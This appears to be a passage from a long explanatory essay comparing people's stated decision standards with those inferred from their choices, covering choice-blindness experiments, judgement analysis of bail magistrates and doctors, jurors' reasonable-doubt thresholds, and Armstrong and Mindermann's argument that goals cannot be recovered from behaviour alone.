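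In their reply, Johansson and colleagues say they claim only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They concede that the choices weren't especially important to the participants, but add that many people have strong opinions about attractiveness. They also point to the supermarket study, which they were then preparing, as a more natural test. They complain that participants in Haggard's own field stare at a revolving clock and report when they felt the urge to move a finger. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't make the card trick more like ordinary life.

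They have a better answer to the concern that participants hid what they noticed. They had tested nearly 500 people by then, and many were astonished to learn about the swaps. Someone who had knowingly kept quiet would have had to fake that surprise. But someone who briefly felt that something was off, and then dismissed the feeling, could still have been surprised.

The supermarket study gave mixed evidence on both objections. Hall and colleagues promised half the shoppers the product they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The gift made no difference for jam, and for tea it lowered detection from 46.3% to 19.6%. Shoppers promised a gift may not like to complain, which would support Moore and Haggard. Hall and colleagues think it more likely that shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice more than they did. Either way, some shoppers misreported what they had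 noticed.

McLaughlin and Somerville report that researchers have since used the method with moral attitudes and political preferences. These studies partly provide the test that Moore and Haggard wanted, although expressing a moral attitude commits people to less than making a moral decision does.

### Traces of undetected swaps

Shoppers' average confidence in their choice was about 8 out of 10, and it didn't differ detectably between real choices and undetected swaps. One might expect lower confidence after a swap if shoppers had privately doubted the second tasting. They also found it about as easy to tell the two products apart in both cases, though for tea the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

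Swaps affect later preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had people choose between the same faces again after some swaps. The second time, people were more likely to pick the faces they had initially rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive at the end of the experiment. Giving a false account of a choice can therefore help create the preference it describes. An observer who saw only the later choices might conclude that the participant had preferred the swapped-in face all along.

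Memory can shift in the same direction. In an early computer version, Johansson gave people a surprise memory test, and they tended to remember the swapped picture as the one they had originally preferred. It is less clear how long the new preferences last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier evidence of a change within seconds of the choice, and McLaughlin and Somerville call for longer-term tests.

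These effects suggest that people accept the swapped choice as their own, but other evidence suggests that some of them notice the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured how much people's pupils widened, which doesn't depend on their willingness to speak up. They report evidence from both pupils and behaviour that people detect swaps without saying so. A participant who knows she has the wrong face and explains it anyway is being polite or playing along, not confabulating. But wider pupils alone don't show that she knows, because her brain might register the mismatch without her becoming aware of it. In that case, her explanation could still be sincere.

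## Bail decisions and medical judgements: working out weights from a run of cases

An experimenter can use the card trick to prove that someone's explanation is false, but not to find out what standard she really used. To estimate that standard, researchers use judgement analysis, also called policy capturing. They fit weights to a long run of one person's decisions and compare those weights with the ones she reports.

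The method's second name, "policy capturing", comes from researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, whose recollections appear in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*. They wanted to assign recruits to jobs in the way that was most valuable to the Air Force, but nobody could tell them what each recruit would be worth in each job. Counsellors were already assigning recruits by judgement, so the researchers decided to "capture" the counsellors' policy in an equation and use it to fill in the missing values. The psychologist Thomas Stewart came to dislike the name after he saw a colleague doodle a stick figure chasing a "policy" with a butterfly net.

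### From cases to weights

In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) explains the procedure through a 1996 study by Sensibaugh and Allgeier. Nine juvenile court judges in Ohio decided whether pregnant teenagers were mature enough to choose an abortion without involving their parents.

The researchers chose six cues, or pieces of information that might affect the decision, from the law and earlier research. These included the teenager's age, her intelligence and her understanding of the risks. They wrote 48 fictional cases in which the cues were nearly uncorrelated. If the older teenagers had always been the more intelligent ones, nobody could have told from a judge's decisions whether age or intelligence mattered to him. Each judge decided every case, said how confident he was, and divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each had counted.

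Next comes the regression. When the judgements are ratings on a scale, the usual formula is linear:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here y is the rating, the x's are the values of the k cues in that case, and e is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The statistician chooses the b's that make the squared errors, added up over all the cases, as small as possible. When the judgements are yes or no, the logistic formula gives the probability of a yes instead:

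P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

The constant b₀ reflects how readily the judge says yes, which depends on her threshold. The other b's show how strongly each cue pushes her towards yes, but their size also depends on how consistent she is. An erratic judge gets smaller b's than a steady one with the same priorities. To compare the two judges, or to compare either with her own report, the statistician puts the cues on a common scale and turns the b's into shares of 100:

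weight of cue i = 100 × |bᵢ| / (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

The fit of a linear regression is usually given as R², the share of the variation in the judgements that the formula reproduces. For the Ohio judges, it ranged from 25% to 56%. Those figures somewhat overstate how well the formula describes the judges, because a regression also fits chance variation. With six cues and 48 cases, it would reproduce an average of about 13% of the variation in random ratings. Fitting the weights on some of the cases and testing how well they predict the rest avoids this problem, though Dhami notes that researchers rarely do so.

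### A judge who reports 60, 30 and 10

Suppose a judge rates the risk of releasing each defendant in a series. She says she gives 60 points out of 100 to the seriousness of the charge, 30 to missed court dates, and 10 to the lack of a fixed address, but a regression on her ratings gives different weights.

| Cue | Reported weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Serious charge | 60 | 20 |
| Missed court dates | 30 | 70 |
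| No fixed address | 10 | 10 |

Both columns average 33.3. To get the correlation, take each weight's distance from that average, multiply the two distances for each cue, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

r = 66.7 / √(1,266.7 × 2,066.7) ≈ 0.04

The correlation is only weak evidence that her report is unrelated to her behaviour, because a correlation over three cues can vary widely. If she had moved 15 points from the charge to the missed dates, and reported 45, 45 and 10, it would have been 0.63. With three pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and someone who ranked the cues at random would get the order exactly right one time in six.

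A more informative test is to predict her ratings from her reported weights. If the cues are independent and vary equally, scores computed from the reported weights correlate at 0.68 with scores computed from the fitted ones, because both sets count all three cues in the same direction. By this measure she knows herself fairly well, but equal weights of 33.3 on each cue would give a correlation of 0.79, so she would have described her decisions better by saying that the three cues mattered equally.

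Equal weights have also done well outside this example. Dhami describes a well-known comparison by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who used several kinds of weights to predict outcomes in four tasks. On new cases, equal weights beat the regression's best-fitting weights in two of the four. A report that predicts someone's decisions well may therefore contain little information specific to her, so it should be compared with equal weights or with what a colleague would have said.

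### A three-question rule for bail

Dhami applied this kind of analysis to magistrates, who handle the great majority of criminal cases in England and Wales. Most are part-time volunteers who sit in small panels. Whenever they adjourn a case, they must either release the defendant on bail, with or without conditions such as a curfew, or send him to custody. The Bail Act 1976 directs them to consider whether he would abscond, offend or interfere with witnesses, given factors such as the seriousness of the charge, his record, his ties to the community and the strength of the evidence.

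For a study published in 2003, Dhami and a student sat in two courts over four months in 1997 and 1998 and recorded what information the magistrates had about each defendant and what they decided. They covered 159 hearings in court A and 183 in court B, recording 25 cues for each hearing. The average hearing took under 7 minutes in court A and under 10 in court B, not counting any time the magistrates spent conferring in a back room.

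She grouped conditional bail with custody, so that every decision either restricted the defendant or didn't, and compared three ways of predicting it. One was a weighted sum of the cues, and another was a sum with equal weights. The third, which she calls the Matching Heuristic, is a short series of questions. A typical version for court A goes like this:

1. Did the prosecution ask for conditions or oppose bail? If so, restrict the defendant.
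2. If not, did the previous court impose conditions or custody? If so, restrict him.
3. If not, did the police impose conditions or hold him? If so, restrict him.
4. Otherwise, give him unconditional bail.

For court B, the questions were whether the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar offence, what the police had decided, and what the previous court had decided. Dhami built each model on part of the cases and tested it on 60 others, and she repeated this ten times with different random splits. The averages were:

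| Share of decisions predicted correctly | Court A, cases used to build the model | Court A, new cases | Court B, cases used to build the model | Court B, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short series of questions | 95% | 92% | 96% | 86% |
| Weighted sum | 89% | 80% | 82% | 73% |

Someone who always predicted unconditional bail would have been right 59% of the time in court A, and someone who always predicted a restriction would have been right 54% of the time in court B. So all these predictions are good, and the questions predicted most accurately. The questions were less dependable in court B, where their accuracy on new cases varied widely from one split to another. Their choice and order also changed between splits.

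Dhami concludes that magistrates did not weigh and add, and that they based their decisions on very little information. The second claim has better support than the first. In court A, the three questions produce the same decisions as a sum in which each "yes" counts for 1 and the magistrates restrict anyone who scores at least 1. The order of the questions makes no difference to the decisions, so we can't tell from the data whether magistrates considered the prosecution's request first. The rule that beat the weighted sum had only a few cues and a threshold so low that any one of them was enough.

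The comparison also used a weaker weighted sum than it might have, because Dhami had too few cases for so many cues, and too much missing information, to run a logistic regression. And a short rule can predict well even if nobody follows it. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, built scores from a handful of features with small whole-number weights, to help people such as judges make better decisions. Across 21 data sets with an average of 20 features each, scores with five features did about as well as logistic regressions on all the available features.

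### Following the prosecutor or agreeing with the prosecutor

After the observations, Dhami sent the magistrates a questionnaire asking what information they considered important when deciding on bail, and about half replied. They mostly listed considerations from the Bail Act. Two magistrates in court A mentioned the prosecution's request and two mentioned the previous court's decision. Nobody in either court mentioned the police's decision.

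If the questions describe how the benches really decided, the magistrates left out most of what influenced them and also departed from the law. A court must reach its own conclusion on bail even when the prosecutor doesn't oppose it, according to JMW's *When "No Opposition to Bail" still results in a remand into custody*, a law firm's note on a 2025 High Court ruling.

But magistrates can agree with prosecutors without deferring to them. Under guidance from the CPS, the public prosecution service in England and Wales, prosecutors should recommend the appropriate course to the court. A prosecutor who does this well will oppose bail when the charge is serious, the evidence is strong and the defendant has absconded before. A magistrate who looked only at those facts would usually reach the same decision. The prosecutor's request might then predict her decision better than any single fact in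 the case, because it reflects several of them.

This is the problem of correlated cues, which the Ohio researchers avoided by inventing their cases. In court A, the answers to the three questions were correlated with one another and with some of the cues that the rule leaves out. Correlated cues make every fitted weight less certain. When two of them correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each one's weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were independent. Dhami also notes that when cues are correlated, different statistical measures of importance can rank them in different orders.

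Other details make it hard to treat the questionnaire as evidence of poor self-knowledge. In court A, the magistrates had no information about the police decision in 101 of the 159 hearings, so they had little reason to list it. Each magistrate also described their own views, but benches of several people made the decisions, so Dhami couldn't compare any one magistrate's answer with that magistrate's weights.

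She had been able to do so in an earlier study, in which individual magistrates decided hypothetical cases alone. Her rule again predicted their decisions better than a weighted sum did, and for most of them it needed only one cue. For some magistrates that cue came from outside the law on bail, but magistrates did not report such cues as influential. This is better evidence that some of them misdescribed their standard.

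A researcher who invents cases can make the prosecutor's request independent of the other cues, but only by including some unusual ones, such as a case where the prosecutor is willing to release a man with a serious charge and a history of absconding. Magistrates might treat such a case differently from those they see in court. Stewart therefore reserves the term "judgement analysis" for studies that use familiar tasks and realistic cases, and he thinks researchers should tolerate moderate correlations between cues.

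### Rheumatologists and paper patients

Researchers have often compared the weights doctors say they use with weights fitted to their judgements. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 British and Australian specialists how much weight they gave to various symptoms and laboratory results when judging the severity of a patient's disease. The specialists then assessed written descriptions of patients, known as "paper patients". Their stated policies accounted for only 39% of the variation in their assessments.

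The paper patients seem to have been realistic enough, since in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* doctors' assessments of them correlated at 0.90 with their assessments of the same patients in person. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983) fitted a separate model to each of two rheumatologists' judgements and accounted for over 94% of the variation with only three clinical variables. The two models differed markedly from each other and from how the doctors believed they were making their judgements.

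The 39% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.62, a little below the 0.68 of the judge who reported weights of 60, 30 and 10. Specialists could therefore have been seriously wrong about their weights and still produced this figure. It also doesn't show whether a specialist's own statement predicted her assessments any better than equal weights or a colleague's statement would have.

A statement of weights also cannot predict the part of a person's judgements that varies at random. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study of 16 insurance managers who rated job applicants from 200 files. The correlation between each manager's ratings and the best linear formula, checked on new cases, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. At the bottom of that range, the formula accounts for a fifth of the variation. Even a perfect report of that manager's linear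 weights would have predicted his ratings no better, so he might have seemed to lack self-knowledge when he was actually inconsistent. Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues, in *Clinical judgement analysis*, found that rheumatologists with similar policies disagreed about patients because some of them applied their own policy inconsistently.

Doherty and colleagues treat the variation that a formula leaves unexplained as inconsistency. Some of it may come from a cue that nobody recorded, or from a rule that isn't a weighted sum. People often say they use such rules, for example that one symptom matters only in combination with another, and a good linear fit doesn't prove them wrong. To separate inconsistency from these other sources, a researcher can present some cases twice. If a doctor gives the same patient two different ratings, no choice of cues or formula will account for the difference.

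Another solution is to test stated and fitted weights on the same noisy judgements. Doherty and a colleague did this in a study of possible sex bias in salaries at their university. Faculty members assigned salaries to anonymous profiles of their colleagues, and forty of them also stated their weights. The researchers then used both sets of weights to predict salaries they had held back from the regression, and the fitted weights predicted better for all forty people. Noise can't explain this result, since it would have hurt both predictions. But the result doesn't show how large the difference was.

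### Picking one's own policy out of forty

Results like these led most researchers to conclude that people have poor insight into their own weights. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty challenged this conclusion in 1989 by changing how they asked. Forty graduating accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, each described by 19 attributes. The researchers fitted a policy to each student's ratings and later invited all forty back, of whom eleven came. Each saw a table of all forty policies, with 19 numbers for each, and tried to find their own.

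Seven of the eleven succeeded. Each had a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding by guessing, so the probability that at least seven would do so is about two in a billion. Doherty and colleagues compare this to how people can't describe their own face well in words and numbers but easily pick it out from a set of pictures. They report that Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, replicated and extended the finding.

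The result is good evidence that fitted weights describe something real about a person, because the students could not have recognised their own weights if these were statistical accidents. It is less clear how much the students knew about their weights. Suppose a student believes she gives location 20 points, and the regression gives it 40. If nobody else's weight for location is above 15, she will still find her own set of weights. To recognise it, she needs to know how she differs from the other students, and she can know this while badly misjudging how much each factor counts.

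The students may also have remembered how they had rated the offers and inferred their policies from that. A friend who had watched them rate the offers might have picked out the right policy too. The experiment didn't include such an observer, so it doesn't show that the students had privileged access. The eleven students out of forty who volunteered may have been unusually interested in their own policies. These problems don't undermine the main objection to the older studies, that someone who can't put her standard into numbers may still know something about it.

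In the first of two studies in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. Some of the policies were fitted to the doctors' decisions, and the doctors had stated the others themselves. The doctors were no better at identifying their stated policies than their fitted ones. So a doctor's failure to recognise her fitted policy doesn't show that it misdescribes her decisions, since she may have just as much trouble recognising the policy she stated.

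In the second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not the weights from a judgement analysis. Perhaps people report what they attended to, so a doctor who checks every patient's age will say that age matters to her, even if it seldom changes what she prescribes. That would fit Ericsson and Simon's account, and her answer would accurately describe what she attended to but not what influenced her decisions.

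### Two models that can both be wrong

A question about importance is ambiguous in other ways too. As with the range of rents, a rheumatologist may call swollen joints very important and still have a low fitted weight for them, because the patients described on paper hardly differed in them. Cook and Stewart (1975) compared seven methods of getting people to describe their own policies, and John and Edwards (1978) catalogue several families of such methods, including ranking the cues, estimating their weights directly, and comparing them in pairs. These methods require different knowledge. Someone may be sure that one cue matters more to her than another but have no idea whether it matters twice as much or five times as much.

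Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that every study of this kind tries to recover two models of the same person, one from her decisions and one from her description of them. If the two don't match, either attempt may have failed, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that she lacks insight. A magistrate who restricts any defendant with at least one of three marks against them, and says so, has described his standard correctly. But a researcher who asks him to divide 100 points among 25 cues has given him no way to express that rule.

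A researcher needs a third description she can trust to find out which of the two models is wrong. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (1978), John and Edwards propose testing both stated and statistical weights against "true" weights that the researcher has established separately. Nobody has true weights for an experienced magistrate or rheumatologist.

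## Jurors and reasonable doubt: the stated threshold and the one their verdicts imply

A threshold is a single number, so people might report it more accurately than a set of weights. The best-studied example is the criminal standard of proof, under which jurors should convict only if the evidence establishes guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts in the United States and in England and Wales refuse to express this standard as a percentage, but legal scholars usually put it at about 90%. They derive the figure from William Blackstone's eighteenth-century view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

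A juror might say she would convict if she were at least 90% sure the defendant was guilty. To check whether such statements match how jurors decide, researchers have tried to infer thresholds from verdicts, and to calculate them from how bad people consider convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one.

### Asking for a percentage

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reported a study in which 69 people on jury duty and 88 sociology students listened to a recorded homicide trial. After deliberating in groups, they said how likely it would have to be that a defendant committed the act for them to find him guilty. Simon had already asked trial judges a similar question by mail. The jurors, students and judges also gave a figure for "preponderance of the evidence", the standard in civil cases, which in law means just over 50%.

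| Average stated threshold | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases | 89% | 79% | 89% |
| Civil cases | 61% | 77% | 76% |

Answers varied widely within each group. About a third of the judges and jurors said they needed a ten out of ten chance that the defendant did it, while 16% of the jurors said five out of ten or less. Anyone who required certainty would almost never convict, so some who said ten may have been stating a principle rather than the threshold they apply. *Human information processing and adjudication* quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who argued that the system does not authorise punishment when a juror recognises a doubt she could quantify.

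The jurors also estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Among those who favoured conviction before deliberating, the average estimate was 78% if they gave their verdict first and 68% if they gave the estimate first. Both figures are below the 79% that jurors on average said they required. The jurors who favoured conviction may have been the ones with low thresholds, so these averages don't prove that any juror applied a lower threshold than she stated. After deliberation, the average estimate among those who still favoured conviction was 83%.

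Asking for an estimate first may also have changed the verdicts. Of the jurors who gave a verdict first, 51% voted guilty, compared with 38% of those who gave an estimate first. The students showed a similar difference, though the groups were small enough that both differences could be due to chance.

Dhami, who studied the magistrates' bail decisions, later worked with Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson to test how much people's stated threshold depends on how reasonable doubt is defined. For *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, they gave 200 employees of a British pharmaceutical company a one-sentence definition each. One definition, based on instructions used in five American states, referred to proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life. Another, based on instructions used in ten states, referred to doubt that would make such a person hesitate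 to act. The average threshold was 89.1% among people who read the "proof" version and 39.9% among those who read the "doubt" version.

Dhami and colleagues asked the second group how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty. A lower answer to that question means a stricter standard, so a person who hesitates at 10% doubt is strict. The paper concludes that the second definition drastically lowers the standard, but if the group's figure of 40% doubt means a 60% probability of guilt, the gap between the groups shrinks from 49 points to 29. Even 60% may not be their threshold for conviction, because a person can hesitate and still convict.

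The same people also answered by the membership function method, rating how well each of 21 percentages, from 0 to 100, could stand in for the phrase they had read. In the "proof" group, the best-fitting percentage averaged 94.6%, but the lowest one that fitted at all averaged only 41.4%. Their average threshold was therefore 41%, 89% or 95%, depending on whether one uses the lowest fitting percentage, the direct answer or the best-fitting percentage. Dhami and colleagues suggest that the direct question is about the minimum acceptable probability, while the best-fitting percentage fully captures the phrase. A best fit near the top of the scale is to be expected, since more proof should make anyone more willing to act.

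Across the two groups, the direct answers and best-fitting percentages correlated at 0.50. Much of this comes from the difference in wording, which moved both averages in the same direction. That shift alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3, even if the two measures were unrelated among people who read the same definition.

### Working back from verdicts

Simon had also devised a way to find a threshold without asking for it. Half the people who hear a trial give a verdict, and the other half estimate the probability of guilt. If 40% of the first group convict, the threshold is the estimate that separates the highest 40% of the second group's estimates from the rest. This "rank-order" method assumes that everyone has the same threshold and that the two groups see the evidence in the same way.

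*In Search of Reasonable Doubt* (Dane, 1985) compared this method with three others. Dane had 168 psychology students read a trial transcript, divided them into 42 juries of four, and used the threshold from each method to reconstruct the students' verdicts. All four methods did better than chance. The most accurate were the rank-order method and one that calculates a threshold from people's views about wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Asking people directly for their threshold was less accurate. The rank-order method had an advantage because it sets the threshold to match the overall share of convictions.

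A larger study, *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025), varied the strength of the evidence. It gave 5,468 people online one short scenario each. In the legal scenarios, investigators had linked the evidence to a suspect with a stated probability of between 20% and 100%, and participants decided whether the suspect had committed the crime. The researchers plotted the share of people who said yes against the strength of the evidence and took the point where the curve crossed 50% as the threshold.

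| Instruction in legal scenarios | Inferred threshold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 82.6% | 79.1–85.7% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 60.7% | 59.2–62.4% |
| No standard given | 55.1% | 52.8–57.4% |

The inferred criminal threshold is close to the 79% that Simon and Mahan's jurors stated, but the inferred civil threshold is 16 points lower than the one they stated. People may therefore apply the civil standard better than they can put it into a number. The comparison is imperfect because the studies are more than fifty years apart and Hartsough and colleagues gave participants a definition of each standard.

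These thresholds also describe groups rather than individuals. Each person made only one decision, so the curve would cross 50% at about the same place whether everyone required 83% or half required 70% and half required 96%. Hartsough and colleagues also measured evidence strength by the participants' own estimates, so the method still relies on self-reports about the evidence, though not about the threshold.

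### A threshold from the costs of error

Legal theorists have used decision theory to analyse standards of proof since the 1960s, according to *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony*. Its basic idea is that a juror's threshold should follow from how bad she thinks each mistake is. Let C be the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty, then

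expected cost of convicting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of acquitting = p × A

She should convict when the first is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × C < p × A

C < p × (A + C)

p > C / (C + A)

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold probability of guilt for conviction is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the ratio is 5 to 4, the threshold is 5/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.56. A researcher can ask a juror to rate how bad the two errors are, then calculate a threshold the juror never stated. Estimates from such questionnaires have been substantially below the standard the law intends.

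The rating scale may be one reason for the gap between stated and implied thresholds. Suppose a juror says she needs to be 95% sure, then rates a wrongful conviction 10 out of 10 for badness and a wrongful acquittal 8. Her ratings imply a threshold of 56%. To match her stated 95%, she would have to rate the wrongful conviction 19 times as bad as the wrongful acquittal, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. She may have meant only that both errors are very bad and a wrongful conviction is worse. The conflict between her answers could also mean that she misjudges her threshold, or that she doesn't decide by weighing how bad the two errors are.

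Hartsough and colleagues tested whether consequences affect the threshold by telling people what would happen to the suspect if they said yes, such as one year in prison or ten. If ten years made a wrongful conviction ten times as bad, a juror with a threshold of 83% should have moved to about 98%. The inferred thresholds hardly changed, although a separate experiment confirmed that people saw the longer sentences as more severe. Perhaps people also thought it worse for a guilty person to escape a longer sentence. If both errors became worse in the same proportion, the threshold would stay the same.

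Simon and Mahan's jurors, by contrast, said they would require an 86% probability of guilt for murder and 74% for petty larceny. They rated a list of offences, which invites people to distinguish between them, while Hartsough's participants each saw one case. Picinali (2013) argues in *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'* that the legal standard shouldn't vary in this way, because reasonable doubt doesn't fit a sliding scale. If he is right, a juror who ignores the harm a wrong verdict would do may be following the law correctly.

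The formula also doesn't guarantee any particular ratio of mistakes. Blackstone's ten to one gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%, but *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* shows that jurors who apply it won't necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. Suppose 90 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and ten are each 50% likely. A juror with a 91% threshold convicts the 90 and acquits the ten. On average, 4.5 of the people she convicts are innocent and five of those she acquits are guilty, a ratio of roughly one to one.

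The direct question, the cost calculation and the membership function give results that differ on average. *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt* (Dhami, 2008) found that they were also uncorrelated, so a person who seemed strict by one measure was no more likely to seem strict by another. All three still predicted verdicts equally well in that study. In *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof*, which used a hypothetical burglary, the membership function predicted verdicts better than the direct question did.

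Unrelated thresholds can predict the same verdicts when a juror's estimate of guilt is well below both. A juror who thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty will acquit him whether her threshold is 60% or 95%, and Simon and Mahan's jurors who favoured acquittal before deliberating gave average estimates of about 30%. Only cases near the threshold provide much evidence of where it lies. Hartsough and colleagues also cite evidence that people who convict state lower thresholds than people who acquit, but it is uncertain whether lower thresholds lead to convictions or people adjust their stated threshold to fit the verdict they have reached.

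### Separating skill from readiness to convict

Two jurors can convict at different rates because one is better at telling the guilty from the innocent, or because one is more willing to convict. Signal detection theory measures these two differences separately. It represents the evidence against each defendant as a single number, which tends to be higher for guilty defendants. The numbers for guilty and innocent defendants form overlapping bell curves of the same width. A juror convicts whenever the number exceeds her cut-off, called her criterion.

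The researcher needs to know who is really guilty, which is possible with staged cases but rarely with real trials. The hit rate is the share of guilty defendants the juror convicts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent ones. The function z converts each share into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two curves are, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them:

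d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a juror convicts 84% of guilty defendants and 50% of innocent ones. Since z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.50) = 0, her sensitivity is about 1 and her criterion is about −0.5. The negative sign means she convicts even when the evidence points slightly towards innocence. A juror who convicted 50% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent would have the same sensitivity, so she would be equally good at telling guilty from innocent, but her criterion would be about +0.5, so she would need much stronger evidence to convict.

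The criterion is a point on the scale of evidence, so it still has to be converted into a probability of guilt. Evidence at the first juror's criterion is exp(d′ × c) = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. The probability of guilt also depends on what share of defendants she believed were guilty before hearing any evidence. At her criterion, guilt is 38% likely if she believed half were guilty and 85% likely if she believed 90% were.

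So this juror might start with an open mind and convict once guilt seems 38% likely, or might presume that most defendants are guilty and convict only once guilt seems 85% likely. More verdicts in cases of this kind couldn't show which is true, because either juror would return the same verdict every time, one through a low threshold and the other through a high estimate of guilt.

Research on serious charges has the same ambiguity. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe one study in which mock jurors raised their threshold when the charge was murder, and another in which people rated the defendant's guilt lower when the offence was more serious. Either change leads to more acquittals, so a researcher couldn't have told from the verdicts alone which had occurred.

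### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this result. They were interested in AI systems that would learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person as having a goal and a decision procedure, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation and has to work out both the goal and the procedure.

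The first result is that any goal fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable decision procedure. If a juror convicts on strong evidence and acquits on weak evidence, we can say that her goal is to finish early and that her procedure is to ignore this goal and convict only on strong evidence. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts every verdict correctly.

It's natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that some of the simplest pairs are empty ones like these:

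- The person has no goal, and her procedure is to do exactly what she does.
- Her goal is to do exactly what she does, and her procedure is to take whichever action best serves that goal at the moment.

Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain a description of it, and these pairs contain almost nothing else. An explanation that people would find reasonable must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the explanation longer, but they present the claim as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

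They also show that every pair of a goal and a decision procedure has an opposite pair that produces the same decisions. Suppose one juror wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and always picks the verdict that best serves this goal. A second juror wants to free the guilty and convict the innocent, but always picks the verdict that serves her goal worst. Both convict the defendants they believe to be guilty. The second description is barely longer than the first, because it only reverses the goal and the procedure.

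Even a small difference in length can matter, because the usual formal version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra binary digit. The ordinary juror might therefore start out more probable than her mirror image, depending on the programming language used to describe them. She wouldn't start out more probable than the empty explanations if those really are shorter.

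Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her call, though they give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win.

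### What the juror's own account could add

Suppose two jurors convict the same man. One says she was 95% sure and needed to be 90% sure, and the other says she was 70% sure and needed to be 60% sure. If both reports are accurate, the jurors differed in both their confidence and their standard, which we couldn't tell from their verdicts alone. We can also check a juror's report against her verdict. If she voted to convict but says she was 70% sure and needed to be 90% sure, at least one of those figures is not the one she decided by.

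But making a statement is also a kind of behaviour. A juror who had the opposite goal and perversely served it badly could give the same interview as the ordinary juror, so we can't use the interview to tell them apart unless we assume that people mostly try to say what is true. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't think we can simply defer to people's own assessments of their rationality. They cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

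Many researchers instead assume that people are roughly rational, often meaning that they make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the perverse juror, who reliably chooses the worst option for her goal. The assumption fails when errors are systematic. If a juror always trusts eyewitnesses too much, a researcher whose model allows only random errors may conclude that she has a low threshold. Researchers can add particular biases to the model, but they need an independent reason to call her trust in eyewitnesses a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they couldn't have learned from observation alone.

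Another reply is to watch the person in more situations. A wide enough range of situations will reveal a perfectly rational agent's goal, and watching more situations also helps with ordinary jurors if we assume they are roughly rational. To distinguish the juror who presumes guilt from the one with a low threshold, a researcher could tell both the exact probability of guilt in a series of cases and see at what probability each starts to convict. If they accept the figures, their presumptions no longer matter. Similarly, one could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. But the mirror-image juror behaves like the ordinary one in every situation, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

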